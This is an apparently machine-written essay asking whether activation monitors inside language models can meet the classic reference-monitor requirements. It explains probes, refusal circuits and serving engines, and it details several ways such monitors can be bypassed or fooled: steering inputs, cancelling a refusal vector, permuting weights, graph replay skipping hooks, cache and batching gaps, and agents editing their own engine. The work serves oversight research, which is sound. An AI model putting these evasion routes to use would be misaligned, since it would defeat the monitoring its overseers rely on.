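# Can an activation monitor inside a language model serve as a security reference monitor?

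## The reference monitor and the activation monitor

A reference monitor is a mechanism in a computer system that checks every security-relevant operation against a policy and lets through only what the policy allows. A 1972 report for the US Air Force made the idea standard and set three requirements. The monitor must check every such operation, the people and programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Security engineers still use these requirements, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies all three to AI agents.

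An activation monitor is a much newer device that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text, and flags or stops behaviour the developer does not want, such as help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the monitors that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also wants more monitoring of this kind because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their output and written reasoning may catch less.

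### The malicious user

James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) is the work of a panel from universities, industry and government. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances, and some with none, to share a computer at the same time, many of them writing their own programs. Until then it had mostly avoided the problem by clearing every user of a machine for the most secret data on it, and guarding the machine and its users against outsiders. This was expensive (the panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent), and it offered no protection once an uncleared person had a legitimate account.

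Anderson calls that person the malicious user, who can program the computer itself to carry out an attack and so does not have to break in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) points out that the user's motive does not change the technical problem, so a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. Designers of commercial systems at the time had meant their controls for accidents and programming errors. The panel concluded that, against a deliberate attacker, whatever controls the execution of programs has to provide the defence, by limiting each program to the data and other programs that its user may use.

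To state such limits exactly, Anderson divides the system into subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can reach for something else: a user, or a program running for that user. An object is anything a subject can reach for, such as a file, a program, a device or a region of memory. Subjects can be objects too, since one program may have the power to stop another. An access matrix then gives each subject a row and each object a column, and the cell where they meet lists the permitted kinds of access. A small invented example:

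| | Payroll file | Weather file | Plotting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | read, write | read | execute |
| User B | none | read | execute |

When a program running for user B tries to read the payroll file, the reference monitor looks up the cell, finds no permission and refuses. It also refuses when the program tries to write to the weather file, because that cell permits only reading. Anderson reserves the term "reference monitor" for this idea, which the panel took from earlier work by Butler Lampson, Scott Graham, Peter Denning and others. Anderson calls the hardware and software that carry it out the "reference validation mechanism". Here "reference monitor" covers both.

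### The three requirements, and a system that failed them

Tamper resistance (Anderson writes "tamper proof") is the easiest requirement to justify, because nobody can rely on the decisions of a mechanism that an attacker can alter.

Complete mediation requires that the system always invoke the check, with no path around it. Anderson argues that if designers suspend the check for some programs, perhaps because those programs need to be fast, nothing restrains them, and the security of the whole system depends on their being correct. The exempt programs become part of the trusted base, so they too must be tamper proof and small enough to analyse. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, adds that the system should check every access, not only the first, because the facts behind an earlier decision may have changed.

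Verifiability requires the mechanism to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system. The second volume puts this more strongly and equates the condition with being capable of proof. In Anderson's scheme, certification requires a proof that an abstract model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the real system corresponds to the model.

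Anderson tests the requirements on GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe. The machine had a bounds register, hardware that confined a user's program to its own area of memory. Taken alone, this was a simple reference monitor. But a program that needed to read from a disk or print a line had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, to do it on the program's behalf. Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, where the machine suspended the bounds check.

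The second volume explains how attackers exploit this arrangement, which was common at the time. A program that may not access a certain region of memory can call an operating system service with parameters the designers did not expect, causing the supervisor to access the region for it. This works even though the hardware checks every instruction of the user's own program. In most systems of the day, the called service could not tell who was calling, so it could not judge whether the request was legitimate.

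Treating the GCOS III supervisor as the reference monitor would remove the exemption and preserve complete mediation, but only by giving up verifiability. Anderson notes that GCOS III and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also already broken into GCOS III, which Anderson considers enough to show that it was not tamper resistant. In the panel's view, a failed attack would have proved nothing.

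The panel proposed ending the supervisor's unlimited access. Some computers already used descriptors, short records that list the references a program may make and that the hardware checks on each reference. If the operating system's services also had to use the descriptors of the user they were serving, most of the supervisor would no longer need to be trusted. Only the code that stores permissions and manages the descriptors would still need to be, and the panel expected that code to be considerably smaller than a whole operating system.

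The monitor only enforces access rules. Anderson leaves the choice of rules, such as who may read the payroll file, to an external authority, and the monitor applies the matrix it is given. The panel also set aside user identification, the protection of communication lines and the physical security of the machine, all of which the monitor depends on.

### What an activation monitor reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

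An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, it has 768 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the input and output words, and says they are hard to understand. No single position in the list reliably represents "the user wants a weapon".

Layers do not replace the vector they receive; they add to it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update at layer k in two steps, where H is the collection of vectors for all the tokens:

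H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

Attn is the attention step, which moves information between tokens. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The running total H is the residual stream. Current commercial models differ from this sketch in their details, but most open models fit it. Because every layer writes into the same stream, a monitor that reads the stream halfway through the layers has access to much of what the model has computed by that point.

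The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It takes an activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the weight in the same position and add up the products. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use this formula as the baseline for more elaborate probes, which add terms for products of two or more entries of h. To train a linear probe, a developer collects prompts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", runs them through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The language model stays as it was. A fixed function, the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability of harm.

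Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of 768, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Multiplying h and w entry by entry gives 3, −0.5 and −1, which add up to 1.5. Adding the bias b gives a score of 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. The developer must choose a threshold, the value above which the system acts. The system would flag this activation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

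Each token in a text gets its own score. Suppose the next token has the activation (0.5, 1, 1). Its score is 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.25, or 0.22 after the sigmoid. If the monitor averages this score with the previous token's, it gets −0.125, or 0.47 after the sigmoid, and does not flag the text at a threshold of 0.5. If it takes the higher of the two scores, it does. The rule for combining scores is therefore as much a part of the monitor as the weights are. Kramár and colleagues found that some rules worked poorly on long inputs, and designed one of theirs to use the highest-scoring tokens so that a short harmful passage would not be missed in a long harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens because a single anomalous token might otherwise cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

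Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only added work is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues achieved accuracy comparable to that of full language models used as classifiers, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

### Thresholds and errors

The true-positive rate of a monitor is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, or one minus the true-positive rate. Raising the threshold never increases either of the first two rates, so a developer who raises it to reduce false alarms may also miss more attacks.

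Small false-positive rates matter because most chatbot users are not attackers. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Developers therefore tend to start from the number of refusals they can tolerate. Kramár and colleagues picked thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model, flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. That figure includes any real attacks, so it approximates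 the false-positive rate only if nearly all the traffic was harmless.

A probe can also carry information but lack a usable threshold. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested a probe on pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, using types of weakness that were absent from its training. The probe scored the flawed version higher in 61 to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This result measures ranking within a pair, but a monitor checking a single piece of code has no repaired version to compare it with, so it needs an absolute threshold. The paper identifies setting that threshold as the main step remaining before deployment.

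### Features and circuits

Some monitors use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active for any one input, which makes it possible to label each feature, for example as "growing a pathogen", by looking at the texts that activate it. The monitor can then check whether the labelled feature is active.

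A transcoder has the same sparse form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder shows what the model represents at a given point, while a transcoder shows how a module transforms that representation.

Both are approximations, and their errors carry over to any monitor built on them. Ladner and Althoff swapped one content word in a sentence for a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. Averaged over layers, the overlap for sparse autoencoders ranged from 0.37 in GPT-2 to 0.78 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Approximation error may not be the only cause of the differences, since the underlying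 model itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of these paraphrases.

Transcoders also help explain where a probe's score comes from. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which transcoder features fed a toxicity probe in Gemma 2 2B and which fed the model's choice of next token. Removing the features that fed only the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When the features that fed only the next token were removed, the token changed every time and the probe's score stayed at 101.8. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, but the toxicity result means that a probe can be right about what the model represents and still be of little use for predicting what it will write next. For example, a model that summarises a harassment complaint has to represent the abuse to handle it properly.

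In other designs the detector is part of the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network that carries out an algorithm a human can understand. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a circuit in which some attention heads (units of the attention step) detect harmful requests, while other heads and certain neurons produce a refusal. Its method strengthens this circuit by scaling the model's weights. Detection and refusal both happen inside the forward pass, without a separate probe to read the activations. This resembles an inlined reference monitor in computer security, whose checking code sits inside the program it monitors.

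### The requirements as questions

A monitor enforces an access matrix by looking up a cell, such as the one for user B and the payroll file, and checking whether it contains "read". A correct lookup is all the policy requires, so an access matrix has no false-positive rate. A probe's output is an estimate, which can be wrong even when every part of the system works as designed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* notes that the policy is a parameter of any reference monitor, so one can change the policy without changing how it is enforced.

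Mediation correctness means that the system applies the monitor's policy to every request as declared. Policy effectiveness means that the policy, given the evidence it uses, detects the behaviour it is meant to stop. A system that applies a probe with a 90% true-positive rate to every request has perfect mediation but misses a tenth of the attacks. If the server skips a flawless probe on some requests, the policy is effective but mediation is incomplete. The 1972 requirements mainly concern mediation, although it is harder to limit the verifiability requirement to mediation when the policy is a set of learned weights.

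For an activation monitor they become these questions:

- Complete mediation: does the serving system run the monitor on every request and every token that the policy covers, and does it act on the result before the output leaves or a tool runs? Or is there some path, like the supervisor state of GCOS III, on which the model works with the check switched off?
- Tamper resistance: can anyone under check alter the weights, the threshold or the rule for combining scores? The numbers in h depend on the user's prompt and on the model's own layers, which further training changes. Does control over either amount to control over the monitor?
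- Verifiability: a linear probe on GPT-2 has 769 adjustable numbers, 768 weights and a bias, which is tiny beside GCOS III. Is the probe the whole mechanism that somebody must analyse, or do the layers that compute h belong to it as well?

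## What must be trusted when the monitor shares the model's computation

An activation monitor depends on the model it watches, because the model computes every number the monitor reads. The programs under Anderson's reference monitor, by contrast, could request a payroll file but could not change the access matrix or the meaning of "read". An activation monitor's trust boundary depends on who can write to its parameters (the weights, the threshold and the rule for combining scores), its input and its verdict. Who can write to each depends on where the developer puts the monitor.

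### Merging a monitor into the program it watches

A conventional reference monitor sits in its own region of memory, where hardware stops the program it monitors from altering it. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) gives two reasons for abandoning that separation. One is the overhead of switching the processor to the monitor and back whenever the program does something the policy covers. *A Language-Based Approach to Security* (Schneider, Morrisett and Harper) adds that the processor must also copy data between the two regions.

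The other reason was that a monitor in the operating system runs only when a program calls the operating system, so its policies can refer only to those calls. A browser might need a rule about how helper programs use the browser's own resources, but if that use involves no system call, the monitor doesn't run.

Erlingsson and Schneider therefore changed the program itself before it ran. Their rewriter inserts checks between the instructions of the program's low-level code, and these checks form an inlined reference monitor. One of their example policies forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. To enforce it, the rewriter adds a variable and inserts code before each file read that sets the variable. Before each send, it inserts code that halts the program if the variable is set.

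These checks share memory with the code they restrain, so their protection has to come from somewhere else. Erlingsson and Schneider set out three obligations. The target program must not be able to:

- modify the variables on which the monitor bases its decisions;
- circumvent the monitor's code, for example by jumping past a check;
- modify its own code or cause other code to run, for example by loading a library during execution, since this could undo the other two protections.

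For Intel x86 programs, they met all three by having the rewriter enforce a basic memory policy alongside whatever policy the user wanted. The memory policy lets the program write only to its own data and jump only to known labels. Their informal proof is by contradiction. If any instruction defeated the monitor, there would be a first one to do so. The check immediately before it would have run, because no earlier instruction had defeated the monitor. That check describes the next instruction accurately, so it would have halted the program before the instruction could run.

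Java's type rules provided most of this protection. They stopped a program from referring to the monitor's variables or jumping into the middle of the inserted code, but the policy still had to forbid loading new classes during execution.

The x86 version added about 5,000 lines of trusted code, far less than the whole of GCOS III. It also relied on the gcc compiler to produce code of a certain form. Enforcing the memory policy alone made three test programs take between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long to run.

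Developers of activation monitors have much the same reasons for working inside the target. A probe can apply rules to anything the model represents at some layer, whereas an output filter can apply them only to text. Moving activations elsewhere can also stall the model. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain that a model can produce activations faster than the link between the graphics processor and the host computer can carry them. The backlog then fills memory and eventually blocks the model.

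### A separate probe that reads copies

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations out of a running model. A small operation inserted into the model's computation copies the chosen vector into a GPU buffer and passes the original on unmodified. Another component then moves the buffer's contents to the host, where a probe can read them. In their tests, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and online serving by about 6%. The inserted operation left the model's output bit-for-bit identical at most positions, but at some it kept the compiler from optimising across neighbouring steps, which introduced small numerical differences.

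Such a probe could even run on another machine. Only the operator needs write access to its parameters, and its own process produces the verdict. Its input is less well protected, because it depends on the user's prompt, the model's layers and the copying mechanism. When the link is overloaded, DMI-Lib either stalls the model or drops some requests, depending on which the operator has chosen. Part of this nominally separate monitor therefore sits inside the target model, and everyone who relies on the verdict has to trust that part.

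Security engineers have used this arrangement before, in virtual machine introspection. *RealmEye* (2026) traces it to Garfinkel and Rosenblum, who proposed in 2003 to detect attacks on a virtual machine by reading its memory from outside, through the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). A later system, Lares, placed hooks inside the watched machine and kept the analysis in an isolated one, a design close to DMI-Lib's. All these systems assume that the hypervisor can be trusted, and for a language model the serving engine has that role.

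### A probe wired into the serving engine

A serving engine is the software that runs many users' requests through a model at once. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine. The plug-in's passive mode captures activations for a probe. Its active mode alters them for activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations at some layer to push the model towards a desired behaviour.

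The engine offers read and write access to activations through the same mechanism. If a steering vector is added at a layer before the probe, the probe reads the altered activation. The plug-in lets individual requests override the operator's settings for the method, strength, layers and vector. An operator who passed this option through to users would let them write directly to the monitor's input. The engine also holds the probe's parameters and verdict in memory, and any other code with sufficient access to that memory could change either.

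The probe itself can be very small. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a rule over sparse autoencoder features, such as "feature 1 or feature 2 is active, and feature 3 is not". On 24 tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the rules used on average 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates, and reached 80.5% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points less than probes that used all 16,000 features. vLLM kept 97–98% of its normal throughput with 1,000 of these monitors running inside it.

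A rule with four gates is small enough to analyse completely, but each of its inputs is a small learned probe. To decide whether a feature is active, the system applies a learned list of weights to the activation and compares the result with a threshold. The trust boundary must therefore enclose these weights, the engine and the model. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who present a framework for such monitors in *Language Model Security Modules*, state that they trust all three and compare the arrangement to inlined reference monitors.

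### A monitor in the model's own weights

The refusal circuit in *From Detection to Refusal* is a monitor that shares the model's computation. Its "safety neurons" belong to the MLPs, which process each token separately, so they can only transform and stabilise signals that other components have already written to the residual stream. Their output contributes to safety to the extent that it points along a "refusal direction", a direction in activation space associated with refusing. The circuit adds this output to the residual stream as its verdict, a vector r. Every later layer adds to the same stream, so if a later component adds −r, the two vectors cancel and the layers after it do not receive the verdict.

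*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) puts the monitor in the weights differently, by training Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to answer questions in a new role, the observer, about what it did in its usual role as an assistant. For example, the observer might be asked whether the assistant ran the code it claimed to have run. The observer's questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context, so they cannot influence the conversation. But the two roles share weights, so training the observer also changes the assistant. The researchers counteracted this with interleaved training that pulled the assistant back towards its original outputs, and the assistant kept its capabilities. However, the other monitoring methods they tested all worked better on average on the retrained assistant, so the training had changed it in a way that matters for monitoring.

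That change was welcome, but because of the same coupling, anyone who trains the assistant for an unrelated purpose also changes the observer's parameters. The trusted part cannot be separated from the checked part, because both use the same weight matrices.

### The three obligations applied to a model

In the table below, the "target" is the model as it processes a user's input.

| Obligation | Separate probe | Probe in the engine | Monitor in the weights |
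|---|---|---|---|
| The target cannot modify the monitor's state | Holds: the state is in another process | Holds for the model, but depends on the engine's other code | Fails for a refusal circuit: the rest of the model writes to the same activations |
| The target cannot circumvent the monitor's code | Holds for the model, but the copying code can lose data | Holds for the model, but the engine can skip the probe | Fails for a refusal circuit: information can flow past it in the residual stream |
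| The target cannot change its own code | Holds while the model's weights stay fixed | Holds while the model's weights stay fixed | Holds while the weights stay fixed; training can rewrite target and monitor together |

The first two placements resist bypass and tampering better than one might expect. An x86 program can jump to a computed address or overwrite memory, and Erlingsson and Schneider had to rule out both. A forward pass follows the steps set by the engine and does not write to its own weights. Text in a prompt therefore cannot make the model skip a probe at layer 20, and only the engine could skip it.

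The observer belongs partly in each column. The model outputs the observer's verdict as an answer that outside software can read, so no later layer of the assistant can cancel it. But the observer works from activations that the assistant's layers compute, using weights the two share.

The third obligation needs more care because model serving has its own version of loading a library during execution. The engine can add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model's own weights. This changes what the layers compute while leaving the original weights as they were. Further training changes the computation more thoroughly. A model working as a coding agent with access to its own serving software could also change the engine's code by ordinary means, which depends on file permissions and has nothing to do with activations.

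*Ring-0 by Default* argues that a reference monitor for an agent must be outside the model. It objects to writing security rules into the prompt because they arrive in the same input as the untrusted data they are supposed to control. This objection applies only partly to monitors in the weights, since a prompt cannot change the weights but does affect every activation such a monitor uses. The paper adds that placing the monitor outside the model is not sufficient, partly because a second model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

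### Who decides what an activation means

The proof for the x86 monitor relies on the check describing the next instruction accurately, a step that an activation monitor cannot reproduce. Erlingsson and Schneider could rely on this because the processor's design fixes what each instruction does. An instruction that writes to memory does so in every program. Someone who writes a hostile program can choose its instructions but cannot change what they do.

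No such design exists for activations. A direction in activation space corresponds to "harmful request" only because training happened to arrange the model's layers that way. Take the earlier example of a probe with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, which gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 1.0, or 0.73 after the sigmoid. Now suppose that an engineer exchanges the first and third entries of the residual stream throughout the model, rearranging all the weights that write to the stream or read from it to match. The model computes exactly the same outputs as before. But the activation for the same prompt is now (0.5, −1, 2), and its score is

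0.75 − 0.5 − 4 − 0.5 = −4.25

which the sigmoid turns into about 0.014. Nobody has touched the probe, and the model behaves identically, but the monitor has gone from a probable alarm to near certainty that the request is harmless.

Ordinary training does not swap entries so neatly, but the example shows that the model's weights determine what a probe's input means, so protecting w and b does not protect that meaning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly describes activation monitors as tied to the geometry of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). The input can also shift while the weights stay the same. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a model's internal representation of harm changes with the wording of a request, so a monitor that relies on this representation has the same blind spots as the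 model.

Older monitors had a milder version of this problem. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the semantic gap in virtual machine introspection, where the outside monitor reads raw bytes but its policies refer to higher-level concepts of the operating system. A monitor that checks every machine instruction had seemed very powerful to Erlingsson and Schneider, but x86 code contains no explicit notion of a "function". Anyone writing a policy about function calls first had to reconstruct them from patterns of instructions, which Erlingsson and Schneider found awkward and error-prone. The bytes and instructions had exact meanings, but at too low a level. Activations are closer to the concepts that a policy needs, but nobody has specified how the model encodes those concepts, whereas an operating system's programmers wrote down the layout of its data.

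Schneider and colleagues recommend annotating code with descriptions of its higher-level structure that a small program can check. A compiler might contain hundreds of thousands of lines, but if it also produces evidence that its output obeys the policy, only the program that checks the evidence has to be trusted, and one such checker took about six pages of C.

The labels on sparse-autoencoder features resemble annotations of this kind and make a monitor's rule readable, but no checker establishes that a feature is active exactly when its description applies. GateWatch takes its feature descriptions from a public database and attaches them after choosing the rule. Without such a check, the trusted computing base includes both the probe and the layers that compute h, which hold billions of learned parameters.

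### The case for hardening a small monitor

One reply is that a small monitor at least takes few resources to defend, so the defender should make it as secure as possible and have it watch the large, vulnerable model. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for hardware attacks. In one such attack, called Rowhammer, an attacker repeatedly accesses certain rows of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows. A few flips can ruin a neural network. In one case they cite, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

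BARE-AI adds counters to the chip that runs the network to collect statistics on each layer's activations, such as the share of values close to zero. A small classifier then measures how far these statistics deviate from a profile recorded when the weights were known to be clean. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits into on-chip memory that is not susceptible to Rowhammer. The weights take up tens to hundreds of megabytes and have to be kept in external memory, where an attacker can use Rowhammer to flip bits.

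Further protection would take little extra hardware at that size. Three copies of the classifier with a majority vote would add 0.086 square millimetres, less than 4% of the area of the smallest chip design that Rahaman and colleagues considered. An error-correcting code would add 12.5% to the storage for the classifier's parameters. Protecting the whole network in the same ways would take far more area and storage. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold if an attacker compromises the firmware that configures the monitor, or plants a malicious circuit during the chip's design or manufacture.

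The argument is convincing for the parameters of a probe. A linear probe on GPT-2 has 769 parameters, which take up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each, so an operator could easily store three copies. But BARE-AI has an easier task than a misuse probe. It compares the network's behaviour with a stored profile from when the weights were clean, so a change in the weights is what it is meant to detect. A misuse probe has to recognise harmful requests that nobody has seen before, and a change in the network's weights can make it misclassify all of them. Storing w in triplicate would not help, because all three copies would give the same wrong answer.

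A monitor with a sound mechanism can still fail to detect attacks, as measurements from a similar device show. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a hardware monitor that compares eight statistics of an image classifier's behaviour with the ranges seen in normal operation. When flipped bits had damaged the classifier's accuracy, the monitor flagged 88.1% of the classifier's runs on average, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. When an attacker had altered images to fool the classifier, the monitor caught only 16.1% of the successful ones from one attack method and 1.3% from another.

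Sateesan and Dushku also checked whether their compact hardware encoding caused the misses. It made the same decision as the full-precision rule on every run, so the misses came from the statistics and the rule. They exclude attacks that tamper with the statistics on the way to the monitor. In their prototype, ordinary software on the board's processor computes these statistics.

### What a separate monitor would lose

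If sharing the model's computation adds so much to the trusted base, a developer might prefer to keep the monitor away from the original run. The monitor would then lose any information available only in that run's activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

The researchers needed a behaviour that cannot be identified from the text alone. In their main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and chose A or B to indicate whether its author was in the wrong. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The researchers also ran each case without the hint, and kept those in which the model's hinted answer agreed with the hint. The monitor had to distinguish answers caused by the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. In a second task, the model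 reviewed a proposed code change, and the hint was an injected note claiming that a human had already approved it.

The monitor was a LoRA adapter that switched on only after the exchange had ended. It therefore did not change the original computation, but it could use all the stored results of that computation to answer a yes-or-no question about it. As a preliminary test, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. Monitors learned to report which had been done, although the text held no clue, so they could read information that existed only in the activations.

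The main experiment compared monitors on the original run with monitors on three altered versions: a paraphrase, the exact text packed into a single message, and the exact text in its original format preceded by an instruction identifying it as a replay. Each version had its own trained monitor, and every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC for the forum task, averaged over five training runs. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

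| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Monitor on the exact text, one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on the exact text, replay notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
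| Model's own answer, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run outperformed the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. On the code-review task, which was tested with two models, the advantages were about 0.01. Losing the exact wording reduced performance far more than losing the exact computation.

All the predictors did worse on cases in which a paraphrase of the anecdote changed whether the hint mattered, which made up about one in six test cases for Qwen3-14B. Monitors on the original run still had the highest average on these cases for every model, often by a larger margin than before. The model's confidence in its answer was a strong predictor overall, but its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these cases than on the easier ones. The original activations therefore seem to matter most where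 behaviour is finely balanced, although Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why.

For most of the monitors "on the original run", the researchers recorded the tokens and put them through the same model again instead of reading the live activations. In a check on Qwen3-14B, this worked almost exactly as well as using the live computation. An operator could do the same by running a second copy of the model on a separate machine to reprocess each conversation for the probe. Steering vectors and faulty plug-ins in the serving engine could then no longer alter the probe's input directly. This would require a second pass through the model, and small discrepancies might appear if the software or batch size differed between passes, since the researchers kept both the same.

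All of these monitors ran on the target model's own weights, so the study does not measure how much worse a monitor built on a different model would perform. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* offers some evidence. Its observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 on tests for behaviour such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger models of other makes, trained on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.684 and 0.647. Another outside model, with no special training, scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the training data evidently suited the first two badly. For the gap between the observer and an outside model, 0.08 is therefore a fairer estimate than 0.2 or more.

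The transcripts in these tests came from Qwen3.6-27B before its observer training, so the observer also did not need the exact original computation, but it did need nearly the same weights. Similarly, when an operator replays conversations on a second copy, the probe's readings on the copy apply to the served model only if the two have the same weights, and the operator has to confirm this some other way.

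## Whether the monitor runs on every request and every token

Engineers who add a probe at layer 20 of a model write a check into the model's program. The serving engine controls how that program runs, and it gains much of its speed by merging, replaying or skipping steps. A probe can therefore be in the code for every forward pass but not run on some of them, or it can run without affecting what the user receives.

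Inlined reference monitors have the same gap between the code as written and what runs. Vanoverberghe and Piessens (2008), in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, inserted checks into .NET programs around each call to a security-relevant method. But the text of such a program does not always show which method a call will run. A virtual call depends on the type of an object during execution, and a delegate holds a set of methods that the program can change as it runs. An attacker could therefore try to bypass the checks by adding a forbidden method to a delegate and calling the delegate. Vanoverberghe and Piessens proved complete mediation for a simplified version of the language, then extended the rewriter that inserts the checks to handle virtual methods and delegates.

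### How a serving engine can lose a check

A GPU is efficient only when it handles many requests at once. With continuous batching, the engine stacks the current tokens of all active requests into one table and runs the layers on the whole table. As soon as one request finishes, the engine gives a row to a waiting request. A probe returns one score per row, and the monitor must match each score to its request.

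Suppose a monitor keeps the highest score so far for each row and stops a request when that score exceeds 0.5. Request A, in row 3, scores 0.73, and the monitor stops it. Request B, a question about gardening, then takes over row 3. Unless the monitor clears the old value, B starts with A's 0.73 and is stopped too. It is worse for security if a harmful request moves into a row that the monitor has already marked as checked and allowed, because the monitor then lets the request through unchecked.

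Replaying a recorded GPU graph can stop a probe from running at all. A forward pass consists of many small GPU operations, which the CPU normally launches one by one. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains how CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, avoid the overhead of separate launches by recording the sequence once and replaying it with little CPU involvement. Only the data values can change between replays, while the operations, data shapes and memory addresses must stay the same.

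The easiest way to attach a probe to an open model is a forward hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Python runs on the CPU, so the recorded graph does not include the function. When the graph is replayed, the layer computes its activations but the hook does not run. The forward hooks in the vLLM plug-in by Ko and colleagues therefore work only in eager mode, in which the CPU launches every operation. By default, the current version of the plug-in builds activation capture into the recorded graph instead.

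Prefix caching can prevent a monitor from reading every token. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, and an engine with prefix caching stores the attention step's intermediate results for that text and reuses them. The layers then compute nothing for the cached tokens, so a probe has no activations to read there. If a user sends the same long document twice, a monitor that must score every token can do so the second time only if it saved the scores from the first. Engines also split long prompts across several passes (chunked prefill), so a monitor that averages over a single pass may cover only part of the prompt.

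Some answers end before the monitor's check is due. If a policy calls for a decision after 64 generated tokens, a 40-token answer finishes without one. Forty tokens are enough for a short command or a list of ingredients.

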